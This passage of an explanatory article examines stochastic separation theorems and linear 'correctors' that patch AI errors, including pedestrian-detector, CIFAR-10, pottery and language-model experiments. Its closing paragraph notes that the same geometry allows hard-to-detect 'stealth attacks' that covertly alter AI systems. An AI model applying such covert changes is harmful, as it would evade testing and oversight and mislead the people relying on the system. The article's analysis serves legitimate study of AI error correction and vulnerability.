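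Zhang proposes other conditions. The coordinates within each class must be independent, the two classes must have different means, and the sum of the variances of all coordinates must stay below a fixed constant as the dimension n grows. Zhang then projects the data onto a line that is not perpendicular to the difference between the means. For a random line, the projections of each class cluster ever more tightly around their mean as n grows, and Zhang concludes that the classes become separable when n is large enough. Zhang also describes the 2017 theorems as requiring symmetric coordinates, but the original cube theorem has no such requirement.

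The conditions are not sufficient for this conclusion. Suppose that two classes differ only in their first coordinate, which is normal with variance 1 and has mean 1 in one class and 0 in the other. All other coordinates are constant. This example meets every condition, but for every n, a random pair of points, one from each class, falls in the right order on any permitted line with a probability of only 76%. On a random line the bands narrow as n grows, but the gap between their means shrinks at the same rate, while the proof treats half of this gap as a fixed distance.

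Zhang recognises that random lines are nearly perpendicular to the difference between the means and suggests starting from the line that joins the means. In this example, that line is the first coordinate axis, where the classes overlap just as much. A bound on total variance also depends partly on the units. Dividing all coordinates by √n makes uniform data in a cube satisfy the bound, although the data still fill all n dimensions, and it also brings the class means closer together. This kind of separation requires the distance between the means to be large compared with the spread of each class along the line that joins them.

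## Can the theorems be used to correct the errors of AI systems?

The theorems justify a narrow kind of correction, in which an engineer stops a system from repeating one known mistake with little risk to its other answers. They don't establish whether the fix will also catch similar mistakes, which depends on how much the errors resemble one another. In experiments, such fixes have caught some errors they were not built on, but the systems usually lost some correct answers as well.

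### How a corrector works

Gorban and colleagues call their add-on a *corrector*. It leaves the original system untouched, so an engineer can remove it at any time. Building and using one takes five steps:

1. Each time the system handles an input, record its internal signals as a vector. In a neural network, these can be the outputs of one of the last layers.
2. Collect many vectors from cases that the system handled correctly. Compute their mean m and covariance matrix S, and discard directions in which the data hardly vary.
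3. Compute the weights w = S⁻¹(y − m), where y is the vector recorded at the error. This is the Fisher discriminant, and multiplying by S⁻¹ has the same effect as whitening the data first.
4. Set a threshold. Gorban and colleagues used the error's own score, which puts the hyperplane through the error. A lower threshold leaves room for similar errors.
5. For each new input, compute the weighted sum. If it reaches the threshold, override the system's answer.

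The theorems cover recognizing an error but not choosing a new answer. For a detector that answers yes or no, the corrector can just reverse the answer. But when a system chooses among a thousand labels, knowing that one label is wrong does not reveal the right one, so the corrector needs another rule or has to pass the case to a person.

### Known errors and new ones

An engineer picks out an error after seeing what the system did, so the choice of point depends on its position. The theorem about a single random point therefore does not strictly apply, but the version for all points does, because it makes every point in the set separable, including any that turn out to be errors.

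Once the corrector is in place, new inputs that the system handles correctly rarely trigger it if they come from the same distribution as before, because a random point almost never lands in the cap beyond the hyperplane.

A corrector built to fix one error will almost certainly miss the next if the two are independent draws from the same distribution, because it separates the first error from new errors as well as from the cases the system handled correctly.

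The position of the hyperplane determines how similar a new error must be to the known one to trigger the corrector. Suppose the hyperplane lies at a fraction α of the known error's distance from the data centre. A new error at the same distance from the centre as the known one triggers the corrector exactly when the cosine of the angle between them, measured at the centre, is at least α. With α = 1, the two must be identical. With α = 0.8, the angle can be up to about 37 degrees, and with α = 0.5, up to 60 degrees.

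Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, but in high dimensions it can be lowered further before they become common. In n whitened dimensions, a typical point of a normal distribution lies about √n standard deviations from the centre. In 100 dimensions, α = 0.5 therefore puts the hyperplane 5 standard deviations from the centre, and about three in ten million correct cases lie beyond it. In 25 dimensions, the same α flags 0.6% of correct cases.

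Gorban and Tyukin raised the question of generalisation at the end of the 2017 paper. They first considered k known errors in n dimensions and a hyperplane whose weights are perpendicular to the difference between any two of the errors. All k errors then get the same score, so the task reduces to separating one point in the remaining n − k + 1 dimensions (76 for 25 errors in 100 dimensions). For independent errors, they expected a single hyperplane to work only for small groups, with k below n. For positively correlated errors, which lie in similar directions from the centre, they expected one hyperplane to separate even some groups of n or more. They gave no theorem for correlated errors, although that case matters most in practice.

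### The pedestrian detector

The main experiment by Gorban, Burton, Romanenko and Tyukin dates from 2016 to 2019. They trained VGG-11, an 11-layer image-recognition network from the mid-2010s, on 114,000 images with pedestrians and 375,000 without. The corrector received the 4,096 outputs of the second-to-last fully connected layer only when the network reported a pedestrian, so it could delete false detections but not restore pedestrians the network had missed.

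The data occupied far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. Two standard rules for counting significant principal components gave 13 and 45. If the data were normally distributed, a hyperplane through a typical point would have about 18 of the 114,000 correct cases on the wrong side in 13 dimensions, and almost certainly none in 45. Gorban and colleagues ran their tests with at least 50 components.

They compared three ways of choosing the hyperplane: the simple formula for a ball, the Fisher discriminant, and a *support vector machine* (SVM), an iterative method for finding the widest gap between two groups.

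| Test | Method | False detections removed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error, average of 25 trials | Ball formula | 1 | 2.1% of 114,000 |
| One error, each of 25 trials | Fisher | 1 | 0 of 114,000 |
| 25 errors together, more than 87 components | Fisher | 25 | 0 of 114,000 |
| INRIA video | SVM | 31 of 31 | 1 of 490 |
| ETH video | SVM | 9 of 9 | 118 of 4,288 |

The ball formula lost about 2,400 correct detections because it omits whitening. The single-error trials confirm that separation works on a real network's signals. They do not show whether the filters generalise, because Gorban and colleagues tested each filter only on the error they had built it from.

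The test with 25 errors is more informative. If these errors had been independent points from the same normal distribution as the correct cases, the best hyperplane with all 25 beyond it would have been only about √(87/25), or 1.9, standard deviations from the centre. Roughly 3% of the correct cases, or 3,500 images, would have been on the same side as the errors. Since none were, the 25 images must have had something in common that set them apart from real pedestrians. It is unclear whether they were real errors, because Gorban and colleagues describe them as false positives from the training data but also report that the network made no mistakes on those data.

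A third video, filmed in the streets of Nottingham, had 2,896 correct and 189 false detections. The Fisher filters removed many more false detections than were used to build them, but filters built from more errors also deleted more correct detections. The SVM removed 13 false detections without deleting a correct one, and after that it lost correct detections more slowly than the Fisher filters did. However, it removed fewer of the errors it had not been trained on.

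The filters generalised to new errors within a single video. Gorban and colleagues trained a new filter for each video, and neighbouring frames often show the same street corner, so a "new" error may be almost a copy of an old one. For INRIA and ETH, they report no tests on errors held back from training. On ETH, the filter also removed 13 correct detections for each false one. They did not test whether a filter built on one video works on another, which would have been closer to what a manufacturer needs.

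### Errors that come in clusters

If errors tend to fall into groups, one corrector per group is more useful than one per error. *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) proposed a *multi-corrector* for this case. A clustering algorithm sorts the known errors into groups, and each group gets its own linear corrector and replacement rule. A dispatcher then sends each new input to the corrector for the nearest group.

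Their theorems replace points with small bodies called granules. A hyperplane that separates a whole granule from the correct cases also catches future errors inside that granule, so the theorems cover generalisation if new errors fall into old granules. However, the limit on the size of the set is much lower for granules than for points. For granules of radius 0.1 in a unit ball with 100 dimensions, with α = 0.9, ϑ = 0.01 and a density at most 37,600 times the uniform one, the theorem allows a random granule to be separable from about 92,000 others. For single points, the limit under the same conditions is about 9 × 10^18.

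The shape of the granule also matters, because a long granule that points towards the centre of the data may reach it, and then no hyperplane can separate the granule from typical data. The construction uses the granule's own centre, and one error is not enough to locate it, so several examples are needed in practice.

For a test, Gorban and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They trained a network on nine of the classes, and it labelled 73% of the test images correctly. They then built a multi-corrector to predict which answers were wrong, using 20 principal components and ten clusters. (In the version they tested, the clusters divide the correct cases, and each linear rule separates one of these clusters from all the errors.)

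On new images, the multi-corrector recognised about 70% of the errors and let through about 70% of the correct answers. This means that among the 9,000 test images it flagged about 1,700 errors and 2,000 correct answers, so more than half of its alarms were false. It had learned something about errors in general, since none of the test images had been used to build it, but it fell far short of the original aim of leaving existing skills undamaged.

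The same paper shows a practical limit to using high dimensions. In a second task, the multi-corrector had to recognise trucks, the class the network had never seen. With 20 components and ten clusters, it took 1.3 seconds to build, compared with about ten hours to train the network, and it generalised well. With 300 components and 300 clusters, its performance collapsed. Each cluster then had about 170 images on average, too few to estimate the covariances reliably in 300 dimensions. Extra dimensions make points easier to separate in theory, but finding the right hyperplane then requires more data.

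With 20 components, there were far more images than the theorems for single points can cover. For uniformly distributed data and α = 0.8, one of these theorems guarantees separation for only 121 points in 20 dimensions. Gorban and colleagues suggest that the correctors worked anyway because the number of clusters matters more than the number of images. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The correctors may also have worked because the task did not require perfect separation.

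### Guarantees without high dimension

*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, takes a different approach. Its correctors accept or reject an AI system's answer, and rejected cases can go to a human expert. The performance guarantee doesn't require high dimension or a particular distribution, but it does require a sample of labelled errors.

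For each label that the system can give, the corrector turns the internal state into a single score. The designer sets the threshold so that the corrector rejects a chosen fraction Δ of the k labelled errors for that label. The probability of rejecting a new error is then at least

(Δ − ε)·(1 − 2·exp(−2kε²))

for any ε between 0 and Δ, and the designer can pick the ε that gives the best bound. The formula comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a classical result about samples. With a probability of at least 1 − 2·exp(−2kε²), the share of sampled scores below any threshold differs from the true share by at most ε. With 288 labelled errors and Δ = 0.917, the guaranteed rejection rate is 81%. With 45 errors and Δ = 0.778, it is only 54%. A similar bound limits the share of correct answers that the corrector rejects.

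This answers the question about new errors that the separation theorems left open, but only if the labelled and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution and the designer chooses the scoring rule without using the labelled cases. The first condition brings back the i.i.d. assumption that the group had criticised as unrealistic. With this guarantee, the idea of correction from a single example is also lost.

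Tyukin and colleagues tested the method on photographs of broken Roman pottery in five classes. Because they had few labelled images, they used the same errors both to compute the Fisher discriminants and to set the thresholds, which breaks the second condition. For two of the classes, the corrector accepted a larger share of the errors in the test than the bound allows. It accepted 7 out of 12 (58%) in one class, where the limit was 39%, and 11 out of 15 (73%) in the other, where the limit was 46%.

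They attribute this to the small numbers. If the true rates were exactly at the limits, chance alone would produce a result at least this bad about 14% of the time in the first case and 3% in the second. Small numbers may therefore explain the first excess, but the second seems more likely to come from using the data twice.

The corrector also rejected most of the answers. The network alone was right for about 42% of the 887 test images. With the corrector, the system answered for only 157 images and was right for 108 of them, or 69%. The remaining answers were more reliable, but the corrector had discarded about 260 of the network's correct answers, roughly 70% of them. This could be acceptable for an archaeologist who wants help with the easy pieces, but not for a pedestrian detector that has to answer every time.

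### Language models

*Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), the journal paper that followed, extends the bounds to cases where some classes become more or less frequent over time. It also applies the correctors to the responses of large language models, without retraining or fine-tuning the models. No tests of these correctors from 2025 or 2026 were found, nor were any evaluations by researchers outside the group.

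Independent research supports the premise that a language model's internal signals contain information about its errors. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025), Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues trained a small verifier that uses a model's hidden states to estimate whether its answer is correct. According to *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), classifiers can also predict from internal signals what type of error a model will tend to make, such as repeating the same wrong answer or giving many different ones. This suggests that at least some errors have recognisable patterns, which a corrector needs in order to be useful.

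The second of these papers also advises care in deploying trained error detectors, because its results indicate that language models encode several distinct notions of truth. A detector that works on one kind of question may therefore fail on another, just as a filter for one street video may not work on the next. Neither paper tests one-shot Fisher correctors, so their results bear only on the method's premise.

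### Malicious changes

The geometry that allows a targeted correction also allows a targeted malicious change. Gorban and colleagues link separability in high dimensions to the vulnerability of AI systems, including to "stealth attacks". A good corrector rarely disturbs correct answers because it affects very few inputs, and a malicious change that affects equally few is hard to notice in ordinary testing.
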